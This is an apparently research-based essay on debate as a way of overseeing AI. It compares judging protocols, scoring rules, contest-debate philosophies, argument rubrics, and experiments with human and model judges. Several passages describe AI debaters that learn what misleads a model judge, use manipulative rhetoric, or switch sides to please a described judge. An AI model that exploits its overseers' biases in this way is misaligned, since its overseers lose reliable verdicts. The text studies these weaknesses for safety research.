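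A *miss* means accepting a wrong answer, and a *false alarm* means rejecting a right one. Suppose first that a miss causes a loss of 3 and a false alarm a loss of 1, as might be true for a hospital about to install the patch. With X, a miss happens $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ of the time and a false alarm $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ of the time. The expected loss is $0.05 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.35$. The user can also ignore the protocol and either accept every answer or reject every answer.

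| What the user does | Miss costs 3, false alarm 1 | Miss costs 1, false alarm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow X | 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35 | 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 |
| Follow Y | 0.75 + 0.025 = 0.775 | 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325 |
| Follow Z | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 | 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.90 |
| Reject every answer | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Accept every answer | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The hospital should use X, which gives a loss of 0.35. If it had only Y, it should ignore Y and reject every answer, for a loss of 0.50. This is because even an answer that Y doesn't flag has about a 34% chance of being wrong, and the hospital should reject any answer whose chance of being wrong is above 25%.

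The second column might describe a researcher who is collecting ideas to test. Accepting a bad idea wastes one small test, but rejecting a good idea means losing it. Y is best here, with a loss of 0.325. With X, the researcher should ignore the flags and accept everything, which gives a loss of 0.50.

Z is no better than X or Y in either column, and by the theorem, the same is true for any other pair of costs. Someone who has X can imitate Z exactly by flagging, at random, 74% of the answers that X flags and 34% of those it doesn't. The share flagged is then $0.9 \times 0.74 + 0.1 \times 0.34 = 0.70$ for wrong answers and $0.4 \times 0.74 + 0.6 \times 0.34 = 0.50$ for right ones. Someone who has Y can do the same with about 92% and 48%.

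Neither X nor Y can imitate the other in this way. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) gives the test as a matrix whose entries can't be negative and whose columns must add up to 1. Getting Y from X would require flagging 59% of the answers that X flags and −31% of the others, which is impossible.

So a standard can be neutral between these goals and still have some content, namely to avoid Z. But it can't settle the choice between X and Y, on which the hospital and the researcher disagree even though both want to know which answers are wrong. "Find out the truth" therefore isn't specific enough to give a complete ranking either.

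The likelihood ratio from the epistemic account doesn't remove the disagreement. A flag from Y is stronger evidence than a flag from X, since it is 10 times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one, compared with 2.25 times for X. But the absence of a flag is stronger evidence under X, where it is 6 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one, compared with about 1.9 times under Y. A judge can use these ratios to weigh the evidence from either protocol, but a developer still has to decide which kind of strong evidence is more worth having.

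### Scoring rules as weightings of decisions

A developer who has the judge report a probability and then scores the report still faces the choice. Michael and colleagues' logarithmic score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that it rewards honest reports, but any proper scoring rule also gives some decisions more weight than others.

To see why, call $t$ a user's *threshold*, so that the user rejects an answer when its probability of being wrong is above $t$. The hospital's threshold is 0.25 and the researcher's is 0.75. If the two costs add up to 1, a user with threshold $t$ loses $t$ from a false alarm and $1-t$ from a miss. Now imagine that many users with different thresholds rely on the same report, and that $w(t)$ is the weight given to users at $t$. If the judge reports probability $p$ that the answer is wrong, the total loss is

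$$\int_p^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt \quad\text{or}\quad \int_0^p t\,w(t)\,dt,$$

where the first expression applies if the answer is wrong and the second if it is right. When the answer is wrong, the users who lose are those with thresholds above $p$, because they accept it.

If every threshold gets the same weight, the losses are $(1-p)^2/2$ and $p^2/2$. These are half the Brier score, a common scoring rule equal to the squared error. If the weight is $1/(t(1-t))$, the losses are $-\ln p$ and $-\ln(1-p)$, which is the logarithmic score. That weight is largest near 0 and 1, so the logarithmic score gives the most weight to users who need to be nearly certain before they accept an answer, or before they reject one.

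The weights can change which protocol looks better. With equal weights, the average loss is about 0.091 for X and 0.093 for Y, so X is slightly better. With a weight of $2t$, which gives more weight to users who are reluctant to reject answers, the average loss is about 0.094 for X and 0.088 for Y. Z's loss is about 0.120 in both cases. An honest judge would make the same reports under either weighting, but a developer who used the average score to choose a protocol would choose X with equal weights and Y with a weight of $2t$.

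### Where the illustration fails

The example treats the error rates as fixed, but debaters adapt to the protocol during training. A protocol that catches 90% of wrong answers at first may catch far fewer once debaters learn which errors it misses. The theorem compares signals with given error rates and doesn't predict how those rates will change.

It also assumes that judges can work out everything their evidence implies. In the receipts debate, the judge had all eight receipts from the start. An ideal Bayesian judge would already know that they came to 120, so Alice's subtotals and Bob's challenges would add nothing. A judge who can't add more than two numbers needs those arguments to know the answer instead of guessing. Arguments often help people see what follows from things they already know, but Blackwell's ordering gives that help no value.

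For judges like this, the ordering can even rank the less useful source higher. A one-page summary written from a debate transcript alone is a garbling of the transcript, so an ideal judge would never do better with the summary, but a tired person with ten minutes to decide might do much better with it. Extra speeches can also hurt a real judge, who may believe a misleading one, while an ideal judge can ignore it or learn something from the fact that a debater made it.

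## Written judging criteria: contest debate and argument-quality rubrics

Anyone who wants several judges to apply the same standard has to write it down. Coaches and judges in academic debate contests have tried to do this, and so have computational linguists who want programs to rate arguments.

### Four ways to judge a contest

In American intercollegiate debate, one side defends a set proposition (the resolution), the other attacks it, and a judge picks the winner. Goodnight and Mitchell (2008), in *Forensics as Scholarship*, describe the tournaments as a specialised laboratory for argumentation. The first judging model to emerge from these tournaments was stock issues, a checklist of what the side proposing a change must show, such as that a serious problem exists and that its plan would solve it. Rival philosophies followed, including those that cast the judge as a blank slate (*tabula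 rasa*), a policymaker, a hypothesis tester or a critic of argument.

The differences between these rubrics show when a weak argument goes unanswered. Suppose Alice is defending the resolution that a hospital should install a software patch tonight. She says the software now crashes on one run in five, but with the patch it crashed on only four of the vendor's hundred test runs. Bob replies that the vendor released the patch on a Friday, and Friday patches always fail. He adds that the only test results come from the company selling the patch. Alice answers that a vendor wouldn't invent figures its customer could check within a day, but she says nothing about Fridays. Bob closes by saying she has conceded that the patch will fail.

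Judges who share a philosophy can still disagree about a case like this, so the four verdicts here are inferences from what a judge is supposed to do under each philosophy.

A tabula rasa judge tries to set aside all personal opinions, including opinions about how to judge, and to decide only from what the debaters say. Walter Ulrich defended this approach in 1984. Such a judge accepts any unanswered claim, even a silly one. Alice could have answered Bob's claim that Friday patches always fail in one sentence, but she didn't, so the judge accepts it, concludes that installing this patch is pointless, and decides for Bob.

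The policymaker judge chooses between courses of action, as a legislator would. *Changing the Game*, an essay on contest debate, describes how this style of judging developed. In its account, debaters attacking the resolution began asking judges to compare the world the plan would create with the status quo, and later with alternatives of their own. Allan Lichtman and Daniel Rohrer were among the style's main advocates. If the hospital runs the software 50 times a day, it can expect 10 crashes tomorrow without the patch and 2 with it. But if the Friday claim is right, every run with the patch will crash. Suppose the judge gives that claim a 2% chance of being right. The expected number of crashes with the patch is then $0.98 \times 2 + 0.02 \times 50 = 2.96$, which is still below 10, so Alice wins. She would lose if the judge gave the claim more than a one in six chance, perhaps because she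 didn't answer it.

*Argument as Hypothesis-Testing* (Zarefsky 2014, first published in the 1970s) treats the resolution as a hypothesis. The judge presumes it false until it survives the other side's attempts to refute it. Bob gave no evidence for the Friday claim, so it is a poor test of the resolution and this judge can ignore it. However, Alice relies on a single set of results from an interested party. She gave a reason to trust them but no independent confirmation. A strict tester would say she hasn't proved the resolution, so Bob would win again.

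In 1983, William Balthrop proposed the "critic of argument", a judge who assesses what the debaters said using an independent understanding of good reasoning. Such a judge would give the Friday claim no weight, whether or not Alice answered it, and might even count it against Bob. Alice offered evidence and a sensible reply to the only serious objection, so she probably wins, though a critic who doesn't trust vendors could disagree.

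Alice and Bob therefore win two votes each. Bob gets one vote for the worst argument in the debate and one for his best argument.

### The blank slate's hidden standards

A tabula rasa judge still has to decide what counts as an argument and what counts as an answer, even though the approach seems the most neutral of the four. If Alice had said "That's ridiculous" about Fridays, the judge would have to decide whether that answered the claim. The debaters might also disagree about how to judge. Alice could argue that unsupported claims count for nothing, and Bob that unanswered claims are conceded. The judge needs some standard to settle that dispute, and taking it from the debaters would be circular because the standard is what they disagree about.

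An essay on Debate Central, a contest-debate website, gives a more practical reason. Contests usually don't allow ties, so judges need rules about which side has the burden of proof and who wins when neither argues better. Opponents of tabula rasa also complained that judges who depend on the debaters for their criteria can no longer act as critics.

Accepting unanswered claims also rewards debaters for making a lot of them. Bob needs five seconds to make his claim about Fridays, while Alice needs longer to explain what is wrong with it. With fixed speaking times, he can win by making more bad arguments than she has time to answer. Christiano's recursive rule for AI debate avoids this problem because Alice only has to defeat Bob's worst claim.

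Contest judging also has its own purposes. *Adaptation to Adjudication Styles in Debates and Debate Education* (2010) sorts judging philosophies by whether the debate seeks truth, a trophy or a better future, and puts hypothesis testing in the truth-seeking group. A chapter in Kišiček and Žagar's *What Do We Know about the World* (2013) lists education, fairness and good competition as the usual goals of judging, and notes that judges can discourage poor arguments. These are reasons to reward whatever makes people better debaters. In AI debate, that is more like using the verdict as a training reward than as advice.

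### The 2017 taxonomy

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and combines them into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions of argument quality. The taxonomy divides overall quality into cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness, and divides those three into eleven narrower dimensions.

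These three headings come from traditions with different aims, and their definitions in the taxonomy still reflect those origins. Cogency is closest to the epistemic approach, and reasonableness comes from pragma-dialectics. Effectiveness comes from rhetoric, which emphasises persuading an audience (Zenker, van Laar and colleagues, 2019, *Goals and functions of public argumentation*).

| Dimension | Question for the rater | Does the definition name an audience or an aim? |
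|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Do acceptable, relevant premises give enough support for the conclusion? | No |
| Local acceptability | Is each premise rationally worth believing? | No |
| Local relevance | Does each premise count for or against the conclusion? | No |
| Local sufficiency | Do the premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion? | No |
| Effectiveness | Does the text persuade the target audience, or strengthen its agreement? | Both |
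| Credibility | Does it make the author worthy of belief? | Not explicitly |
| Emotional appeal | Does it create emotions that make the audience more open to the arguments? | Both |
| Clarity | Is the language correct and unambiguous, without needless complexity or digression? | No |
| Appropriateness | Does the language support credibility and emotion, and suit the issue? | Aim |
| Arrangement | Do the issue, arguments and conclusion come in the right order? | No |
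| Reasonableness | Does the text help resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept? | Both |
| Global acceptability | Does the audience accept the arguments and the way the author states them? | Audience |
| Global relevance | Does the text help people reach a conclusion on the issue? | Aim |
| Global sufficiency | Does it rebut the counterarguments one can anticipate? | No |

Some of the dimensions marked "No" still depend on an audience or aim in practice. A text that is clear to a programmer may not be clear to a nurse, and the right order depends on what the reader already knows. In their survey of theories, Wachsmuth and colleagues describe an acceptable premise as one the target audience should rationally believe, although their own definition leaves the audience out. Sufficiency depends on the stakes, as it did for the programmer and the hospital. Local relevance is the most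 likely to be independent of both audience and aim.

### How far the annotators agreed

To test the taxonomy, seven of its authors first rated 20 comments on all 15 dimensions. Their agreement was poor, with no dimension above 0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. After discussing the results, they rewrote the guidelines, and three of them rated 320 short texts from online debate portals on a scale from 1 to 3. The texts covered 16 issues, with ten for each side.

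All three raters agreed that 304 of the texts contained an argument. For these, the pair of raters who agreed most had alphas ranging from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. All three gave the same score to between 17% and 45% of the texts, depending on the dimension. One text argued for banning plastic water bottles because they pollute the land and make companies huge profits, and the raters scored its effectiveness 1, 2 and 3.

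Wachsmuth and colleagues find majority agreement more encouraging. At least two of the three raters gave the same score for 87.5% to 98% of the texts. But three people choosing scores at random would reach such a majority 78% of the time, and more often if they favoured one score. Global sufficiency reached 98% largely because few texts rebutted any counterarguments, and 231 of the 304 got the lowest score.

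The raters also barely separated the three main dimensions. Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness had correlations of 0.75 to 0.81 with one another, and of 0.81 to 0.86 with overall quality. Good arguments may tend to be good in every way, or raters may form a general impression that influences every score, which would also explain why they agreed most about overall quality. Wachsmuth (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, trained programs to predict the scores from the text alone, with moderate success, but found that a length bias in the corpus weakened the result, since such programs may partly learn to measure how much someone wrote.

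### Language models as raters

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, asked whether models could replace human raters. They gave 12 open-weight models 13,952 pairs of arguments on 20 topics. For each pair, the models chose which argument had better logic, which had better rhetoric and which did more to settle the disagreement, or called it a tie. The researchers compared these choices with those of crowdworkers.

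The best model, Llama-70B with three worked examples for each topic, agreed with the crowdworkers 52.9% of the time. Always choosing the argument labelled A would have given 46.9%, and random choice 35.8%. Ocampo and colleagues report a moderate Cohen's kappa of 0.49. Kappa is meant to correct for chance, but random answers score 0.29 here instead of about 0, so the 0.49 indicates less agreement than it normally would.

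The models did somewhat better at ranking. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength $\gamma$ and sets the chance that argument $i$ beats argument $j$ at

$$\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}.$$

An argument with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. Llama's rankings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the human rankings, compared with 0.10 for always choosing A. Their correlation with Qwen2.5-72B's rankings was much higher, at 0.83, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they apply a human standard.

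Spelling out the criteria didn't help much. One version of the prompt turned the taxonomy's narrower dimensions into comparative questions, such as which argument had the more acceptable premises. Llama agreed with people about as often as before, and four of the five smallest models agreed less often. This wasn't a strong test, because the models had to give their final choice without writing out any reasoning about the questions. The models are also older, and the strongest current ones may do better. It's also unclear how often even a perfect rater would agree with the crowdworkers, because only one of them judged each pair.

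Experts who have rated the same pairs haven't agreed much either. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two legal experts compared arguments for the same side of a case and said which was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, where about 90 would be expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments least persuasive, but neither expert did.

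*Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication* (2025) has models rate financial arguments for strength, specificity, persuasiveness and objectivity. One of its score definitions requires at least two premises. Raters can apply that rule consistently, but an argument with one good premise is often better than an argument with two bad ones.

### Persuasive debaters and highly rated arguments

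A debater can win more often while making arguments that score worse on a rubric. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found this in debates on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their views on 300 questions, five times each, and then reworded the questions. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently and treated those answers as the models' beliefs.

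The models then debated each other in three rounds, with about 200 words per turn. In the main format, both debaters wrote at the same time and each argued both sides. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. Its instructions were to decide both which debater made "the more convincing case" and which answer was right, so they mixed persuasiveness with correctness. All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed.

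A different model, GPT-5-chat, rated argument quality by comparing individual arguments in pairs. Each pair came from one model on one question, with one argument for that model's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat was not told which model wrote the arguments or what that model believed. It judged the arguments against the writer's belief to be clearer, more relevant to the topic and better supported by evidence. The study used no human raters.

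Carro and colleagues take the win rates as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. They suggest that arguing against what one believes might, like lying, take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, though they doubt that findings about human liars apply to AI.

The judge's own opinions could explain the win rates instead. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same answer to a given question in about 85% of the debates, whoever was arguing for it, and Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial part. If the judge shares most of the debaters' moral views, a debater arguing for its own belief is usually arguing for the judge's too. Shared views wouldn't explain the quality ratings, because a rater with the same views would be biased towards the arguments it rated lower. Perhaps the less popular side needs more explanation, as a case for taking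 a bribe needs more evidence than a case for refusing one.

The debaters' prompts also described a judge whose opinions conflicted with the debaters' own beliefs, but the actual judge had instructions to be objective. When the models could choose a side, they often switched to the one the described judge would like, and they rarely switched without such a description. In debates where one side spoke after the other, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings, which is the last-word advantage that Demski worried about.

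The judge and the rater answered different questions, so their results don't contradict each other. But a developer who wanted to reward "the better argument" would have to choose between them. The rubric wouldn't settle the choice, because none of its criteria covered whether the premises were enough to justify the conclusion.

### Criteria without weights

Without weights, a list of criteria can rank two arguments only if one does at least as well as the other on every criterion. Suppose Alice supports the patch with a thousand clean runs, and a rater gives her 3 for cogency, 1 for effectiveness and 2 for reasonableness. Bob supports it by praising the programmer and gets 1, 3 and 2. With equal weights, they tie at 6. If cogency counts double, Alice wins 9 to 7, and if effectiveness counts double, Bob wins by the same score. The taxonomy contains no weights, and Wachsmuth and colleagues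 expect people will often care about only one of the main dimensions at a time.

The high correlations in their corpus suggest that the weights would rarely matter for ordinary debate-portal texts. The weights could matter much more in training, because a debater rewarded for a higher total may learn to make arguments that raise the easiest score and neglect the rest.

Developers could reward cogency alone, or require a minimum level of cogency before anything else counts. Either rule would suit someone who wants to know whether the patch works, but the reason for choosing it would then come from the purpose of the debate, as the dilemma about neutral standards predicts. Written criteria therefore give a judge a useful list of things to look for, but not a single standard. Even if only cogency counted, judges would still have to decide how much support is enough, and the raters in 2017 often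 disagreed about that.

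## Whether persuading human judges leads them to the truth

Judges who struggle to score arguments can still say which answer they believe after a debate. Choosing the winner this way rewards the more persuasive debater, so it serves an epistemic standard only if true answers are more persuasive than false ones. Researchers test this with questions whose answers they know and the judges don't. One debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, so the share of judges who end up right is also the share of debates won by the debater defending the right answer.

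### Stories the judge couldn't read

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates between people, most of them students on New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software verified. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were equally accurate with both methods.

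The analysis of the judges' mistakes gives some reason to expect that better debaters would help judges reach the right verdict. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater arguing for the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancy, 52% of wrong verdicts came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, and a more skilful consultant would presumably be better at obscuring it.

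Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stories from the same collection but had language models do all the debating. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. To make some debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues generated up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most likely to persuade the judge. When the judge was a model, more persuasive debaters made it more accurate, because the selection helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. More persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

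This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reward persuasion, but the setting suits debate unusually well. The story determines which answer is right, and certified quotations limit what a debater can make up. Khan and colleagues point out that without these quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. The judge also starts with no opinion about the story because they haven't read it. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

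### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about it and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. Someone with broadly correct beliefs can still misjudge a specific claim, as when a person who rightly thinks masks offer protection wrongly rejects the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

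Judges first called a claim true or false and rated their confidence. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and judges could question them. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream beliefs, final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, the gap was under 5 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The two groups of debate judges began at almost the same accuracy, 64.2% and 62.0%, so people's general views on COVID-19 hardly predicted how well they judged these claims. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about whether debate can correct a mistaken outlook than its recruitment might suggest.

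The consultancy sessions show that persuasion can leave fewer judges with the right answer even when the truth is more persuasive. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, while judges who started with the right answer switched only 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. But judges usually started out right, so more of them switched from right to wrong (71) than from wrong to right (62).

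Rahman and colleagues also compared the judges' confidence with their accuracy, using the Brier score, on which lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always reported 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy. They were overconfident under both methods, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

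Two language models rated how the debaters and consultants tried to persuade. By their ratings, about two thirds of debates included conflicting evidence, and emotional appeals were very rare. But this style isn't a reliable sign of truth, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer appealed to critical thinking somewhat more often than those arguing for the right one.

### People who begin with a false belief

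In a 2026 study of human and model judges, Carro and colleagues tested more directly whether debate corrects false beliefs. For each of ten scientific and technological developments, they wrote a true and a false general belief, along with ten pairs of more specific statements. For supersonic aircraft, the true belief is that they exist, and the false one is that nobody has built a reliable one. One of the pairs on this topic sets the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s against the false statement that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

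Carro and colleagues analysed answers from 507 people across five experiments. Participants first chose the general belief they held, then chose the specific statement they thought was correct and rated their confidence in that statement. They then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn, and answered the question about the specific statement again. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

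In the main debate experiment, the accuracy of 92 judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, corrected for multiple comparisons). With consultancy, the accuracy of 80 judges fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The starting figure of 41.3% depends partly on the study's design. Carro and colleagues wanted about half the judges to hold the false general belief, and when the sample wasn't balanced, they removed people from the larger group at random. The 45 judges with the false belief were right about the specific statement 20% of the time before the debate and 44% after it. The other 47 went from 62% to 70%. If nine in ten judges had held the true belief, the same results within each group would have raised overall accuracy from about 58% to 68%, a much smaller gain but a higher final score.

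On a choice between two statements, 57.6% is also close to chance. Of the 92 judges, 53 were right, and a group of that size would do at least that well by guessing about 9% of the time. The result is good evidence that debate moved these judges towards the truth, but not that it made them reliable.

In two other experiments, participants also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 in the other, but neither rise was significant after correction. Across all three experiments, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The final score is clearly above chance, but the gain is 10 points instead of 16.

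It is less clear that debate beat consultancy. A significant gain with one method but not the other doesn't show that the methods differ, and in samples this small, the gap between final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be chance.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. For example, after reading the debate about American policy, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Judges in this test scored 50.6% on the original question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question after it. The second score wasn't significantly above chance (corrected p = 1.0). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because the score is close to the 57.6% in the main experiment. But the uncertainty around that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better,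 so the data don't rule out a large difference.

These judges probably did so much worse than the ones who got 88% right partly because the debaters had no passage to quote. In the supersonic debate, one side described Concorde's commercial flights and the other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had never heard of Concorde had only one debater's word against the other's. Reasoning helps even less with a question such as how many quantum computers a consulting firm expects to exist by 2030.

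### Which judges change their minds

Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both recorded each judge's answer before and after, so readers can calculate from their figures how often each method misled a judge who had been right and how often it corrected one who had been wrong.

| Experiment | Right at first, then wrong | Wrong at first, then right |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
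| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

In both studies, debate misled far fewer of the judges who had started with the right answer than consultancy did, but it didn't correct more mistakes. This makes sense because someone in a debate always defends the judge's first answer, which gives the judge a reason to keep it whether it is right or wrong.

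In both studies, judges who began with the wrong answer were about three times as likely to change sides during a debate as judges who began with the right one. Some of these changes may be noise, since a judge who guessed at first may guess differently later. But if everyone were guessing, judges who began right would switch as often as those who began wrong. The truth therefore seems to have been more persuasive than falsehood in these debates, although more than half of the judges who began with the wrong answer kept it.

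### Asking for an honest opinion

These experiments asked judges what they believed, as Vanessa Kosoy recommends for AI debate. If the verdict is only advice, the user can allow for its weaknesses, for example by ignoring unsure judges. Khan and colleagues found that verdicts given with at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 94% of the time and made up 65% of all verdicts. Carro and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern. When they pooled judges from several experiments, accuracy was 61% overall and 74% among judges whose confidence was at least 75.

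Honest opinions are riskier as a training reward. In Carro and colleagues' main experiment, the true answer won only 44% of the debates judged by the 45 people who began with the false general belief. If Alice could choose which answer to defend before judges like these, she would win more often with the false one. Averaging over all the judges hides this problem, but a debater in training could learn which false beliefs are common and defend those.

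Yet of the same 45 judges, thirteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and two switched the other way. Rewarding debaters for changing the judge's mind, instead of for the final verdict, would therefore have favoured the truth here. Demski similarly observes that judges in school debates reward good arguments for a side they still don't believe.

That is an inference from the numbers, which Carro and colleagues didn't test, and such a reward would have its own bias. A judge who is 95% sure of the truth can move only slightly towards it but a long way from it, so Alice would have a reason to look for true beliefs to attack. If the protocol assigns her a side, the two rewards give her the same incentives, because she can't affect what the judge believed before the debate.

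Either reward also depends on what persuades the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric shifted the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. However, the study included only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one model judge.

### Juries

One possible remedy is to use several judges. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, after they had already answered. With majority voting, 43.1% of groups chose the right statement before the debate and 62.5% did after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both changes were statistically significant (p = .028).

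These tests compare groups before and after a debate, so they don't show that a group judges better than a single person. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, individuals were right 58.6% of the time after the debate. If three judges are each right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.586$ this is 63%, almost exactly what the groups achieved. Voting therefore seems to have added about 4 points, and most of the rise from 43.1% came from the debate. Weighting the votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups.

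By the same formula, a jury does worse than a single judge when each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right 44% of the time, as in the group that began with the false general belief, a majority of three is right 41% of the time, and larger juries would do worse. In Carro and colleagues' data, groups in which most members had begun with the false belief were right 42% of the time under majority voting. Voting cancels out errors that differ between judges, but it reinforces a mistake that most of them share. Training a model against a jury would therefore reward it for exploiting shared mistakes.

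Deliberation made judges more confident without significantly improving their accuracy. In one experiment, two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, one person deliberated with two language models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase wasn't significant, and confidence rose again.

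### Feedback and explicit criteria

Judges might also improve if they learned how often they were wrong. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every debate and, while the judges were deciding, showed them the score they would get if either answer turned out to be right. These judges were fairly well calibrated overall but too sure of themselves when their confidence was high. Because every judge received the same feedback, the experiment can't measure its effect.

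Comparing the studies doesn't settle the matter either. Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after the initial training, and their judges did slightly better and tended to be underconfident. But they had chosen the best 21 of 30 candidates, based on how well the candidates agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. They also used different debaters, so the better results aren't evidence against feedback.

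The evidence on explicit criteria is weaker. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations, a criterion of sorts that directs them to something they can check. A model judge became less accurate without the quotations, but that tests the value of the quotations, not of the instruction. Model judges also sometimes believed unverified quotations despite the instruction. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues compared people who had written criteria with people who had none. To find out whether criteria help, researchers would need to show the same debates to judges with written criteria and judges without, and include debates in which the more persuasive side is wrong.

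## What happens when a model judge's verdict is the training reward

Training a debater takes far more verdicts than people have time to give, so a model would have to supply most of them. That model may be too weak to tell right answers from wrong ones. It may also judge well at first and get worse as the debaters learn what misleads it. Most experiments can reveal only the first problem, because they use models to judge debates but don't train debaters on the verdicts.

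### Results from 2024

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested four model judges on nine sets of questions with two possible answers. When only the debaters could read the article that a question was about, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than it was without help. On questions about mathematics, logic or general knowledge, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped a little or not at all, and it made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters.

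Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every kind of question. Kenton and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which the model argued for the answer it would have given anyway. Judges believed a consultant about as often when that answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected many more wrong answers, but also some more right ones.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on a judge's verdicts in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The debaters were copies of a small model, Llama3-8B, that argued about stories the judge couldn't read. At each turn, the researchers sampled two speeches, continued the debate from both, and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they first trained on human judges' verdicts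 because it had agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

The fully trained debaters won 82.5% of their debates against a version that had only learned to imitate transcripts, and the judge was 4 points more accurate with them. Training also made consultants more persuasive, but the judge was no more accurate with them. The debaters had learned to quote the story almost twice as much, while the consultants repeated the same few passages. A second judge that wasn't used in training largely agreed with the first about which debaters were most convincing, but agreed much less about the consultants, apparently because they had learned what worked on the first judge.

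Refutation contributed less than the 2018 proposal would suggest. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate, and 75% of the time when it read speeches for both answers by consultants who never saw each other's arguments. Most of the benefit seems to have come from reading both cases together.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues studied judges that can see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic can only help them check the answer. They used programming problems and visual puzzles, whose answers a computer can verify, and paired stronger debaters with weaker judges in five ways. They measured each judge's macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

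| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Correct verdicts the judge had checked for itself (consultancy, then debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
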